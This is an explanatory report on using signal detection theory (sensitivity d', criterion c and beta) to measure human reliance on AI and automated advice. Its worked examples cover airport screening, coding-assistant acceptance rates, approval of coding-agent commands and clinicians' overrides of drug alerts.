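# Signal detection theory as a framework for human reliance on automated and AI advice

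## What does signal detection theory measure?

Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of how people and machines choose between two answers when the evidence is uncertain. It measures sensitivity, which is how well the decision maker can tell the two situations apart, and the criterion, which is how much evidence the decision maker requires before giving the positive answer. Engineers and psychologists developed the theory in the 1950s for radar screens and experiments on hearing and vision, and researchers have since applied it to medical diagnosis, jury verdicts, factory inspection and lie detection. Since the 1980s they have also used it to study people who work with an alarm, a decision aid or, more recently, an AI system that gives advice.

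The two quantities matter for advice because a person who follows bad advice may be unable to tell that it is bad, or may be willing to accept almost anything the system suggests. A count of right and wrong answers does not distinguish between these reasons.

### Four outcomes and two distributions

An airport screener, for example, might look at the X-ray image of a bag while an AI system displays the verdict "threat" beside it. The screener's decision, considered first without the AI, has four possible outcomes, because the bag either contains a weapon or does not, and the screener either searches it or lets it pass. If the bag contains a weapon, searching it is a hit and letting it pass is a miss. If the bag is harmless, searching it is a false alarm and letting it pass is a correct rejection.

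The hit rate is the share of dangerous bags that the screener searches, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless bags that the screener searches. The remaining dangerous bags are misses, and the remaining harmless bags are correct rejections. As Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) point out in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, the two rates therefore fully describe performance on this kind of task. Both are needed to measure skill, because a screener who searches every bag has a perfect hit rate without distinguishing dangerous bags from harmless ones.

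The theory assumes that, before answering, the screener forms an impression of each image that ranges in strength from "nothing here" to "certainly a weapon". Bags with weapons leave stronger impressions on average, but not every time, because a pistol seen end-on may look like a battery, a hairdryer may look like a pistol, and the screener's attention drifts. Over many bags, the impressions from harmless bags form one bell curve, and those from dangerous bags form a second, overlapping curve further along the scale. The screener sets a threshold somewhere on that scale and searches every bag whose impression exceeds it. The hit rate is the share of the dangerous-bag curve above the threshold, and the false alarm rate is the share of the harmless-bag curve above it. In the theory's terms, dangerous bags are "signal" and harmless bags are "noise".

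Signal detection theory applies even when the evidence is easy to perceive. In *Signal Detection Theory and Methods for Evaluating Human Performance in Decision Tasks*, O'Brien and Feldman give the example of height. A person can read "5 feet 6 inches" correctly and still be unsure whether it is a man's height or a woman's, because the two distributions overlap. In a 1971 experiment they describe, Kubovy, Rapoport and Tversky had people sort heights this way and observed a sensitivity consistent with the value implied by the means and spread of the numbers. This matters for advice, where the evidence is often a legible sentence or a figure on a screen.

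### Computing sensitivity and the criterion

Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the averages of the two curves, measured in standard deviations (the usual unit for the spread of a bell curve). If d' is 0 the curves lie on top of each other and the screener cannot tell the bags apart. Nobody can observe the curves directly, but the hit rate and the false alarm rate are enough to recover the distance:

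d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve below which that proportion of cases lies, measured in standard deviations from the average. Half of all cases lie below the average, so z(0.50) is 0. About 84% lie below the point one standard deviation above the average, so z(0.84) is about 1. By symmetry, z(0.16) is about −1.

Stanislaw and Todorov work through a case with a hit rate of 0.9332 and a false alarm rate of 0.3085. Put into the screener's terms, with 1,000 dangerous bags and 1,000 harmless ones, that comes to about 933 hits, 67 misses, 309 false alarms and 691 correct rejections. The z-value of 0.9332 is 1.5 and that of 0.3085 is −0.5, so

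d' = 1.5 − (−0.5) = 2.0

If 93.32% of dangerous bags exceed the threshold, the threshold is 1.5 standard deviations below the average dangerous bag. If only 30.85% of harmless bags exceed it, it is half a standard deviation above the average harmless bag. The two averages are therefore 2 standard deviations apart, which is the distance the subtraction gives.

The criterion, c, measures where the threshold lies relative to the neutral midpoint between the two curves:

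c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

For the same screener, c = −½ (1.5 − 0.5) = −0.5. The threshold is half a standard deviation below the midpoint, on the side of the harmless bags, so this screener leans towards searching. Psychologists call such a threshold liberal. At c = 0 the screener leans neither way, and a positive c means that the screener leans towards letting bags pass, which is called a conservative threshold.

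Beta (β), an older measure of the same threshold, is a ratio of likelihoods. At the screener's threshold, the dangerous-bag curve has a height of 0.1295 and the harmless-bag curve a height of 0.3521, so β is 0.1295 / 0.3521 = 0.37. A dangerous bag is therefore only about a third as likely as a harmless one to produce an impression of exactly that strength, and the screener searches any bag that produces a stronger one. A β of 1 is neutral, and values below 1 favour "yes". When the two curves have the same spread, the natural logarithm of β equals c multiplied by d', here −0.5 × 2.0 = −1.0.

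Stanislaw and Todorov note that many specialists now prefer c for describing behaviour, because β changes with sensitivity even when the threshold stays the same distance from the midpoint. At c = −0.5, for example, β is 0.37 for a screener with a d' of 2 and 0.61 for one with a d' of 1. Researchers still use β because it is the natural measure for working out where the threshold should be, given how common weapons are and how serious each kind of mistake is.

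### Moving the threshold

Instructions can change how readily the screener searches bags, even if the screener's eyesight and training stay the same. The screener might be told to search on slight suspicion after a police warning, but only on strong suspicion when the queue is long. The table gives the rates for five thresholds at a constant d' of 2. The second row is the case computed above. The last column assumes equal numbers of dangerous and harmless bags, which is unrealistic for an airport.

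| Criterion (c) | β | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Share of bags judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 0.14 | 98% | 50% | 74% |
| −0.5 | 0.37 | 93% | 31% | 81% |
| 0 | 1.00 | 84% | 16% | 84% |
| +0.5 | 2.72 | 69% | 7% | 81% |
| +1.0 | 7.39 | 50% | 2% | 74% |

The hit rate falls from 98% to 50%, and overall accuracy varies by ten percentage points, but the screener's ability to tell weapons from hairdryers stays the same. Anyone who compared the first and third rows on accuracy alone would conclude that the second screener was better. Stanislaw and Todorov list several common scores with this defect, including the hit rate, the proportion of correct answers, and the hit rate minus the false alarm rate.

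Plotting the hit rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold gives a curve that bows towards the top left corner, called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Each level of sensitivity has its own curve, and changing the threshold only moves the screener along it. To get more hits at the same false alarm rate, the screener needs greater sensitivity, which corresponds to a higher curve. If two screeners each search 31% of harmless bags, the one with a d' of 2 would find 93% of the weapons and the one with a d' of 1 would find 69%.

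The area under the curve is a second measure of sensitivity. It runs from 0.5 for a person who cannot tell the bags apart to 1 for a person who never makes a mistake, and a d' of 2 corresponds to about 0.92. Researchers can trace the curve without changing anyone's instructions if they ask for a graded answer instead of yes or no. A scale from 1 ("certainly harmless") to 6 ("certainly a weapon") has five possible cut-offs, which give five points on the curve. Researchers can also use graded answers to check whether the two bell curves have the same spread. The formula for d' is based on the assumption that they do, which cannot be tested with a single pair of rates.

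The distinction between sensitivity and criterion has had practical consequences. In 1949 the radiologist Garland told the Radiological Society of North America that colleagues sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. This disturbed the profession, which could not explain it. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, part of the explanation was that radiologists used different criteria, and the remedy was to read all the images once with a liberal criterion, then reread the positive ones with a conservative criterion. They also report that quality inspectors often catch fewer faulty items late in a shift, usually because their criterion has changed. Factories have adopted remedies that address this change and would fail if the cause were declining sensitivity.

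### From radar to automated monitors

The theory's first users were concerned with radar operators, who must decide whether a blip on a noisy screen is an aircraft. Acoustics Today (2021) traces the work to the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan in the 1950s, where Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall wrote mathematical papers on ideal signal detectors and Wilson "Spike" Tanner applied their ideas to human perception. Until then, researchers in psychophysics, the study of how sensations relate to physical stimuli, had mostly judged an observer's sensitivity by hits, with rough corrections for false alarms. *A decision-making theory of visual detection* (Tanner and Swets, 1954) treated seeing a faint light as a decision, and David Green and John Swets gave the theory its standard form in their 1966 book, *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*.

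The most important step for the study of advice was *Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985), which modelled an automatic monitor and a human operator as a single detection system. In automated factories, flight decks and power-plant control rooms, the monitor raises an alert and the operator then checks it. The two watch noisy channels that are partly correlated. Designers usually set the monitor's threshold to give the best balance of detections and false alarms for the monitor alone. In this model, that setting does not give the best performance for the monitor and operator together, because their joint performance depends heavily on how the operator responds to alerts.

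### Two ways to apply the theory to advice

Researchers now apply signal detection theory in two ways to a screener paired with an AI, and d' and c mean different things in each.

The first way follows Sorkin and Woods. The signal is still a state of the world, such as a weapon in the bag, and the AI's verdict is one more input to the screener's decision. The AI is also a detector, with its own hit rate, false alarm rate, sensitivity and threshold. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) and *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) use this model, with a fixed threshold for the aid, to study how much responsibility a person bears when working with one. In the 2023 study, the ideal human user has a lower threshold when the aid has reported a signal and a higher one when it has not. A threshold that changes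 with the aid's verdict is called a contingent criterion.

Under this first approach, researchers measure how well a person judges the world without the aid (unaided sensitivity) and with it (aided sensitivity). In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) had people judge whether images made of random dots contained more blue or more orange, with and without an automated aid that was right 93% of the time. The theory requires only two states and a decision about which of them holds, so the researcher can call either colour the signal, even though neither is one in the everyday sense.

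This approach conveniently puts the advisor and the person's other evidence on the same scale. In an experiment from the early 1990s, O'Brien and Feldman asked people to decide whether a simulated system was working normally or failing. Participants had four gauges, each with a d' of 0.649, which together could support a d' of 1.298. They also had an automated expert. The experimenters varied its d' from 0.191, much worse than a single gauge, to 2.774, far better than all four together.

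The second way changes what counts as the signal. It is now the correctness of the advice, and the person's two possible responses are to accept it or to reject it. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, use the theory like this. They label the rate at which people follow correct AI advice the hit rate and the rate at which people follow incorrect advice the false alarm rate. To avoid confusion with judgements about the world, it is better to call these the correct-acceptance rate and the wrong-acceptance rate. The formulas are the same as before:

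d' = z(correct-acceptance rate) − z(wrong-acceptance rate)

c = −½ [z(correct-acceptance rate) + z(wrong-acceptance rate)]

Here d' measures how well a person tells good advice from bad, and a negative c means a general readiness to accept advice. The evidence on the underlying scale is now how believable the advice seems, rather than how threatening the bag looks. The person judges this from whatever information they have, such as their own reading of the image, the AI's explanation, and the AI's record so far.

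This second sense is close to what many researchers mean by appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), which examines how studies measure reliance on AI, adopts a definition that requires people both to discriminate correct from incorrect advice and to act on that discrimination. Accepting incorrect advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance.

The two approaches score the same event differently, as the screener's eight possible cases make plain.

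| Bag | AI's verdict | Screener | As a judgement of the bag | As a judgement of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon | "Threat" | Searches | Hit | Accepts correct advice |
| Weapon | "Threat" | Lets pass | Miss | Rejects correct advice |
| Weapon | "Clear" | Searches | Hit | Rejects wrong advice |
| Weapon | "Clear" | Lets pass | Miss | Accepts wrong advice |
| Harmless | "Threat" | Searches | False alarm | Accepts wrong advice |
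| Harmless | "Threat" | Lets pass | Correct rejection | Rejects wrong advice |
| Harmless | "Clear" | Searches | False alarm | Rejects correct advice |
| Harmless | "Clear" | Lets pass | Correct rejection | Accepts correct advice |

Accepting wrong advice can thus produce either a miss or a false alarm, depending on what the AI got wrong. A person can also have high aided sensitivity but no sensitivity to the quality of the advice. Suppose the AI has a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 10%, and a screener follows a random 90% of its verdicts and does the opposite on the rest, without looking at any image. The screener then searches 82% of the dangerous bags and 18% of the harmless ones, an aided sensitivity of 1.83 that comes entirely from the AI. But the screener accepts correct and wrong verdicts equally often, 90% of the time, so the screener's sensitivity to the quality of the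 advice is zero.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) provides data that show how the second approach separates d' from c. It reports an experiment on different ways of presenting advice from a multi-modal AI, one that draws on more than one type of data. The AI was right on 75% of trials. In one condition participants followed 67.8% of the correct advice and 56.2% of the wrong advice; in another they followed 77.4% and 64.6%. By the formulas above, d' is about 0.31 in the first condition and 0.38 in the second, both very low. The value of c falls from −0.31 to −0.56. The conditions therefore differed mostly in participants' readiness to accept advice. This agrees with the study's interpretation that its conditions changed how often people followed the AI but not how well they told correct advice from flawed advice.

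Studies also differ in which decisions they include in the rates. Berger and colleagues count only the cases in which the person's first answer differed from the AI's, because they assume that people who already agree with the AI will not change their minds. Other studies count every case. Suppose an AI gives 100 pieces of correct advice, and the person had already reached the same answer in 70 cases and switches to the AI's answer in 10 of the other 30. The correct-acceptance rate is 80% over all cases but 33% over the disagreements, so values of c from the two kinds of study are not comparable.

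### Which response counts as the hit

Within the second approach, authors also disagree about which event to call the signal. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, write about people whose job is to catch an AI's inaccurate or unfair outputs. They define the signal as the AI's error, a hit as catching that error, and bias as the tendency to report errors. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence*, which describes two online experiments on checking information that an AI had extracted, also treats the task as error detection. Berger and colleagues credit Langer and colleagues with the general idea but count accepting correct advice as a hit.

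The choice of what counts as a hit does not affect sensitivity, but it reverses the sign of the criterion. In the first condition of *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, if a hit means catching an error, the hit rate is the 43.8% of wrong advice that participants rejected, and the false alarm rate is the 32.2% of correct advice that they rejected. The z-values are −0.16 and −0.46, so d' is still 0.31, but c changes from −0.31 to +0.31 and beta becomes its reciprocal. The same participants are liberal in accepting advice under one convention and conservative in reporting errors under the other. Both descriptions are correct, but a reader who compares values of c across papers without checking the convention can get the direction of the bias backwards.

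From here on, when a person judges advice, the positive answer is "accept". A negative c means that the person tends to accept advice whatever its quality, and a positive c means that the person tends to reject it. This report uses the terms hit rate and false alarm rate only for judgements about the world, made by a person or a machine.

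## What does an agreement rate leave out?

Hospitals and software companies often sum up how people use advice in a single number, the share of the advice that they accept. This is the agreement rate. Some publications call it the acceptance rate, the approval rate or concordance, and hospitals often publish its complement, the override rate. The number depends on how often the AI is right as well as on what people do with correct and with wrong advice. If p is the AI's accuracy, meaning the share of its advice that is correct, then

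agreement rate = p × correct-acceptance rate + (1 − p) × wrong-acceptance rate

The two acceptance rates determine d' and c. Many different pairs of them give the same agreement rate, so the agreement rate alone is not enough to work out the pair.

### Three users who agree equally often

In an invented example, Ana, Ben and Chloe each receive 1,000 pieces of advice from an AI, 800 correct and 200 wrong. Each person accepts 820 pieces.

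| User | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Agreement rate | d' | c | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 720 (90%) | 100 (50%) | 82% | 1.28 | −0.64 | 82% |
| Ben | 656 (82%) | 164 (82%) | 82% | 0 | −0.92 | 69% |
| Chloe | 760 (95%) | 60 (30%) | 82% | 2.17 | −0.56 | 90% |

The last column assumes a task with two possible answers, so a person who rejects wrong advice gives the right answer. Ana is therefore right on the 720 correct pieces of advice she accepts and the 100 wrong pieces she rejects.

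Ben accepts correct and wrong advice at the same rate, so he could have produced his results without looking at any cases. The AI alone would be right 80% of the time, so Ben's involvement lowers accuracy by 11 points, while Ana's raises it by 2 and Chloe's by 10. An employer deciding whether human review is worth paying for needs to know these differences, which the 82% agreement rate doesn't show.

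*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) shows how much final accuracy can vary at the same agreement rate. In its example, a person receives ten pieces of advice, seven of them correct, and accepts seven. If the person accepts all the correct advice, final accuracy is 100%. If all three rejections fall on correct advice, the person accepts four correct pieces and three wrong ones, and final accuracy is 40%. A person who could not tell correct advice from wrong advice would average 58%.

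A low agreement rate does limit accuracy. In a two-choice task, anyone who accepts less than 2p − 1 of the advice from an AI with accuracy p must end up less accurate than the AI, however well they distinguish correct advice from wrong advice. For an AI that is 90% accurate, this threshold is 80%. Only 10% of its advice is wrong, so a person who rejects more than 20% must reject more correct advice than wrong advice.

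*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) formally separates how much advice people accept from which advice they accept. It compares a person with an ideal decision maker who must accept the same share of the advice but chooses the cases where the AI has the largest expected advantage over the person's own answer. The person's shortfall against this ideal is "discrimination loss", and the further loss from accepting too much or too little advice overall is "reliance loss". Ana, Ben and Chloe differ only in discrimination loss, although the paper counts only the cases where the person and the AI initially disagree.

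### When the AI changes and the user does not

Suppose Ana's employer replaces the AI with one that is right 95% of the time, and she still accepts 90% of correct advice and 50% of wrong advice. Her agreement rate rises from 82% to 88% because she now sees more correct advice, which she usually accepts. A manager might wrongly conclude that she trusts the AI more. Ben's agreement rate would stay at 82% with any AI, since he accepts correct and wrong advice equally often. Real users may adjust to a better AI, but a rise in agreement is not evidence that they have.

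In September 2025 the AI code editor Cursor published figures that fit this pattern. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain) describes a new model for Tab, the feature that suggests code as a programmer types. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and the acceptance rate was 28% higher. If programmers did the same amount of work with both models, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). Withholding 21% of the old suggestions, all of them ones that programmers would have rejected, would have raised the acceptance rate by 27%. The figures are good evidence that Cursor cut out unwanted suggestions, which is a real benefit to its users, but they don't show whether programmers became more or less careful or how much of the accepted code was faulty.

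Training an AI to raise its acceptance rate may also change the kind of advice it gives. GitHub's *The road to better completions* (October 2025) reports that the company originally optimised its coding assistant, Copilot, for the highest possible acceptance rate, but later realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also counts the accepted characters that remain in the programmer's code, and it reports a 20% increase in these. Retention is better evidence of quality than acceptance because programmers delete some suggestions soon after accepting them, but they also keep code with bugs they haven't noticed.

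Hospitals can change an overall rate in the same way by changing the mix of alerts. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, a 2026 study of one hospital, 96.9% of mandatory alerts, 54.2% of warnings and 0.99% of reminders led to an intercepted prescription. Over all 123,914 alerts, the rate comes to 33%. If the hospital switched off the reminders, the rate would rise to 56% without any change in how doctors respond to the other alerts.

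### Reading a fall in overreliance

Researchers can avoid these problems by reporting over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) and under-reliance (rejecting correct advice) as separate rates. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* examines 22 studies, of which 13 used over-reliance as a separate metric and 8 used under-reliance, so at least five reported over-reliance but not under-reliance.

That omission matters. Suppose that Ana's employer adds a warning beside the AI's answers, and her wrong-acceptance rate falls from 50% to 31%. It would be true to say that her overreliance fell by 19 points. If her correct-acceptance rate also fell, from 90% to 78%, then

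d' before = 1.28 − 0.00 = 1.28

d' after = 0.77 − (−0.50) = 1.27

Her sensitivity has hardly changed, but her criterion has moved from −0.64 to −0.14. She is more reluctant to accept advice, whether correct or wrong, and no better at telling which advice is wrong. With the 80%-accurate AI, she now rejects 38 more of the 200 wrong pieces of advice but also 96 more of the 800 correct ones, so her final accuracy drops from 82% to 76%.

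The same fall in overreliance could accompany better or worse discrimination, depending on what happens to the correct advice:

| Wrong-acceptance rate | Correct-acceptance rate | d' | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (before the warning) | 90% | 1.28 | 82% |
| 31% | 90% | 1.78 | 86% |
| 31% | 78% | 1.27 | 76% |
| 31% | 65% | 0.88 | 66% |

If wrong acceptance falls and correct acceptance holds steady or rises, discrimination has improved, and no calculation is needed. If both rates move in the same direction, the reader has to calculate d', because the difference between the rates can change even when discrimination does not. After the warning, the gap between Ana's two rates widens from 40 points to 47, but her d', assuming equal spreads, is the same.

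Final accuracy cannot replace the two rates either. Schoeffer and colleagues construct a case in which an AI is right 70% of the time and two kinds of explanation each raise a person's accuracy from 50% to 60%. With the first, the share of advice the person accepts falls from 50% to 30%, and all the accepted advice is correct. With the second, the share rises to 90%, and the 10% they reject is all correct.

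Agreement and accuracy are much more informative in combination. In a two-choice task, a reader who knows the AI's accuracy p, the agreement rate G and the final accuracy F can recover both acceptance rates:

correct-acceptance rate = (G + F − (1 − p)) / 2p

wrong-acceptance rate = (G − F + (1 − p)) / 2(1 − p)

For Chloe, these give (0.82 + 0.90 − 0.20) / 1.60 = 95% and (0.82 − 0.90 + 0.20) / 0.40 = 30%. Schoeffer and colleagues offer an online tool that solves equivalent equations. Readers can therefore calculate d' for any study that publishes all three totals, even if d' doesn't appear in the study.

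### Approving a coding agent's commands

Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs software on a user's computer. In manual mode, it asks permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Anthropic uses the figure to support replacing the prompts with an automatic check. The company suggests that many users approve by reflex, but grants that most of the commands are probably safe.

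The 97% approval rate is weak evidence for this. If 97% of the commands were safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them, and so would a user who approved a random 97% without reading. The rate also covers only the prompts that still appear, and 62% of users have at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Anthropic notes that users reject 3% of permission requests but 39% of plans, so they evidently do not approve everything put before them. But the rejection rate may also be higher for plans because they are wrong more often than individual commands, or are more a matter of taste.

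Anthropic has stronger evidence from an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. They knew they were being evaluated but not for what, and they worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, so the wrong-acceptance rate was about 86%. That rate is alarming in itself if people behave similarly on real projects, because the harm from a dangerous command does not depend on how many safe ones the user approved.

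Anthropic does not report how often the same testers approved safe commands, so their sensitivity (d') is unknown. If they approved 97% of safe commands, like users in the field, d' would be about 0.78. At 99.5% it would be about 1.48, and at 86% it would be zero.

The testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Their sensitivity may have fallen, but a shift in the criterion alone could also produce the whole decline. For example, if testers approved 97% of safe commands early on and 99.5% later, d' would be 0.93 at both times. The example of tired factory inspectors makes a criterion shift a serious possibility, and the approval rates for safe commands would help to distinguish the two explanations.

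Users can also supervise an agent by interrupting it, which an approval rate doesn't measure. The Decoder reports that, in another Anthropic study from 2026, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its work steps compared with 5% for new users. Someone who looked only at approvals would conclude that experienced users supervised less.

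### Overriding alerts in hospitals

Clinical software warns doctors about risks such as allergies and harmful drug combinations, and doctors override many of the warnings. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a 2025 review, cites override rates for drug-interaction alerts of 49% to 96% across health systems, with a median of 87%. At one medical centre, doctors received an average of 48 alerts per admission, and reviewers later judged 92% of them clinically insignificant, leaving about four that mattered. A doctor who accepted only those four would have the same override rate as one who overrode 92% at random, but the second doctor would dismiss nearly all of the important warnings. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes the danger that overriding becomes a habit and doctors dismiss true alerts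 along with false ones.

Breaking the rate down by type of case can provide some clues. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes affect how they break down common painkillers. Clinicians accepted 63% overall, but the rate ranged from 43% in rheumatology to 96% in emergency care. They accepted 40% of alerts for patients who had taken such drugs before and, by subtraction, 96% of the rest. These differences show that clinicians were not overriding alerts at random. Some may have reasoned that a patient who had tolerated the drug would tolerate it again, which is often sensible, and others may have renewed a familiar prescription out of habit, but the rates don't distinguish between these explanations.

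Doctors may override an alert without rejecting its advice. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, a 2025 study of an alert about blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, doctors overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts, or about 60%. In 650 of those cases, the doctor's stated reason was to repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient first. Counting these 650 overrides as rejected advice would badly overstate how often doctors disagreed with the alert.

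Some reports give the accuracy of the accepted advice, which differs from the correct-acceptance rate, the share of correct advice that was accepted. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, a 2026 study, clinicians accepted the AI's diagnosis in 395 of the 499 cases where it differed from their own, and 379 (96%) of the accepted diagnoses were correct. The correct-acceptance rate also depends on how many of the 104 rejected diagnoses were correct. In 33 of those cases the clinician's final answer was right, so the AI must have been wrong. If the AI was right in all the other 71, the clinicians accepted 84% of its correct diagnoses and 33% of its wrong ones, a d' of about 1.45. If it was wrong in any of the 71, d' would be higher, so in this study the published counts are enough to show that the clinicians discriminated between correct and wrong advice.

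People can also agree with advice that did not influence them. *Guiding Antibiotic Therapy with Machine Learning* (2025) reports that physicians' choices matched the recommendations of a decision aid called OneChoice in 87.8% of cases. It treats a kappa of 0.76 as confirmation of "accurate alignment". But kappa corrects only for matches expected by chance, so a doctor and an AI that make the same mistakes will also score well.

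An agreement rate leaves out how often people would have given the same answer without the advice. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), physicians who saw an incorrect AI diagnosis gave the same diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When the AI ran in the background and physicians never saw its diagnoses, they still gave its wrong answer in 19 of 47 consultations (40%). The difference was not statistically significant, so much of the apparent acceptance of wrong advice may be error that the physicians would have made anyway. For this reason, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, infer reliance only from cases where the person's first answer differs from the AI's.

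## How readily should a person accept advice?

The two acceptance rates describe how a person responds to advice, but not whether they should accept more or less of it. Ideally, they would accept all the correct advice and none of the wrong, but that requires always knowing which is which. Without that knowledge, a person has to balance the risk of accepting wrong advice against the risk of rejecting correct advice. The best balance depends on how often the AI is wrong, how harmful each kind of mistake is, and how well the person can tell correct advice from wrong.

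### Deriving the best threshold

Take one piece of advice that seems believable to a certain degree. The AI's record bears on whether it is correct, and so does the likelihood ratio: how much more often correct advice seems believable to exactly that degree than wrong advice does. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies the two. With p as the AI's accuracy,

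odds that the advice is correct = p / (1 − p) × likelihood ratio

The person also needs to know what is at stake. If the advice is right, the stake is the difference in value between accepting it and rejecting it. If it is wrong, the stake is the difference between rejecting it and accepting it. Accepting is the better bet when the odds that the advice is correct, multiplied by the stake when it is right, exceed the stake when it is wrong. The threshold lies where the two are equal:

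best β = (1 − p) / p × (stake when wrong / stake when right)

The first factor is the odds that the advice is wrong. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* gives the same rule for judgements about the world, with the base rate of signals in place of the AI's accuracy. The rule is about as old as the theory. *Atomoxetine modulates the relationship between perceptual abilities and response bias*, which applies it to the choices of monkeys, credits it to Tanner and Swets. Because ln β equals c multiplied by d', the position of the threshold on the evidence axis is

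best c = ln(best β) / d'

Only the ratio of the stakes matters, not their absolute size. This helps outside the laboratory, where people can rarely put a value on both mistakes. Lynn and Barrett (2014), in *"Utilizing" Signal Detection Theory*, mention a study of eyewitness line-ups that assumed a ratio of ten to one.

Ana, the invented user who accepts 90% of correct advice and 50% of wrong advice, has a d' of 1.28. Her AI is right 80% of the time. If accepting wrong advice is as bad as rejecting correct advice, the best β is 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25, and the best c is −1.39 / 1.28 = −1.08. With that threshold, Ana would accept about 96% of correct advice and 67% of wrong advice, and would judge the advice correctly 83% of the time. Her actual c is −0.64, so she is slightly too reluctant to accept advice.

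Now suppose each piece of advice is to release a payment, and releasing a fraudulent payment does ten times the damage of delaying an honest one. The best β becomes 2.5 and the best c becomes +0.72. The best user now accepts only 47% of correct advice and 9% of wrong advice.

The table, also an illustration, compares several policies over 1,000 pieces of advice for a person with Ana's sensitivity. Rejecting a piece of correct advice loses 1 unit. Accepting a piece of wrong advice loses 1 unit in the fifth column and 10 in the last.

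| Policy | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Accuracy | Cost if mistakes are equal | Cost if wrong acceptance is ten times worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 100% | 100% | 80% | 200 | 2,000 |
| c = −1.08 | 96% | 67% | 83% | 168 | 1,375 |
| c = −0.64 (Ana) | 90% | 50% | 82% | 180 | 1,080 |
| c = 0 (neutral) | 74% | 26% | 74% | 261 | 730 |
| c = +0.72 | 47% | 9% | 56% | 441 | 599 |
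| Reject everything | 0% | 0% | 20% | 800 | 800 |

The neutral threshold is not the best in either column. With equal costs, it makes the person less accurate than the AI, because it is set as if correct and wrong advice were equally common, when correct advice is four times as common. With unequal costs, the best policy is only 56% accurate, and Ana's present habits would do more damage than rejecting all advice.

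Lynn and Barrett give a milder case of the same conflict between accuracy and value. They simulate a perceiver with a d' of 2 who earns 10 points for each right answer, loses 15 for a false alarm and loses 1 for a miss, with signals on half the trials. With a neutral threshold, the perceiver reaches the highest possible accuracy, 84%, and earns an average of 7.1 points per decision. Moving to a stricter threshold, with a c of 0.4, lowers accuracy to 82% but raises the average to 7.5 points.

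### Why the best user accepts so much wrong advice

The person accepts 67% of wrong advice because their sensitivity is limited, not because they are careless. Their threshold is the best one when accepting wrong advice and rejecting correct advice are equally bad. Advice exactly at this threshold is as likely to be correct as wrong, because correct advice is four times as common overall but wrong advice is four times as likely to seem exactly that believable. A stricter threshold would reject more additional correct advice than wrong advice, so being more suspicious would increase the person's total errors.

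*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) draws a distinction that fits this result. Under "outcome-graded" reliance, the common standard, accepting advice is appropriate if the advice turns out to be correct. Under "strategy-graded" reliance, it is appropriate if the AI could be expected to do better than the person. The paper gives the example of two identical loan applications on which an AI gives the same advice. One borrower defaults and the other repays, so by the outcome-graded standard a lender who follows the advice both times acts appropriately only once. In a second example, a person who is right 60% of the time is unsure of an answer and has advice from an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. Accepting the advice is sensible, even on the rare occasion when it is wrong.

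Measurement still requires outcomes, because both acceptance rates are calculated from them. But it is a mistake to treat every acceptance of wrong advice as a failure of judgement. Guo and colleagues point out that this leads to a contradiction. When a person working with an AI does worse than the AI alone, researchers infer that the person relied on it too little. Yet when they count the errors, they find that most came from over-reliance.

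Both observations can be true of one person. Suppose that, with the 80%-accurate AI, someone accepts 97% of correct advice and 90% of wrong advice. In 1,000 cases, this person rejects correct advice 24 times and wrong advice 20 times, which makes them slightly less accurate than the AI. Of their 204 errors, 180 come from accepting wrong advice. However, the best c for their d' of about 0.6 is −2.3, and their actual c is −1.6. Unless their sensitivity improves, they can become more accurate only by accepting more advice, including more wrong advice.

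As this case shows, the best threshold also depends on sensitivity. Lynn and Barrett stress this because many users of the theory assume the two are unrelated. They are measured separately, but the less a person can tell from the evidence, the further the best threshold moves from neutral. Ben, who cannot tell correct advice from wrong advice at all, should accept everything from the 80%-accurate AI, which would raise his accuracy from 69% to 80%. For Chloe, with a d' of 2.17, the best c is −0.64, and her actual c is −0.56. The same level of scepticism would therefore be wrong for at least one of the three.

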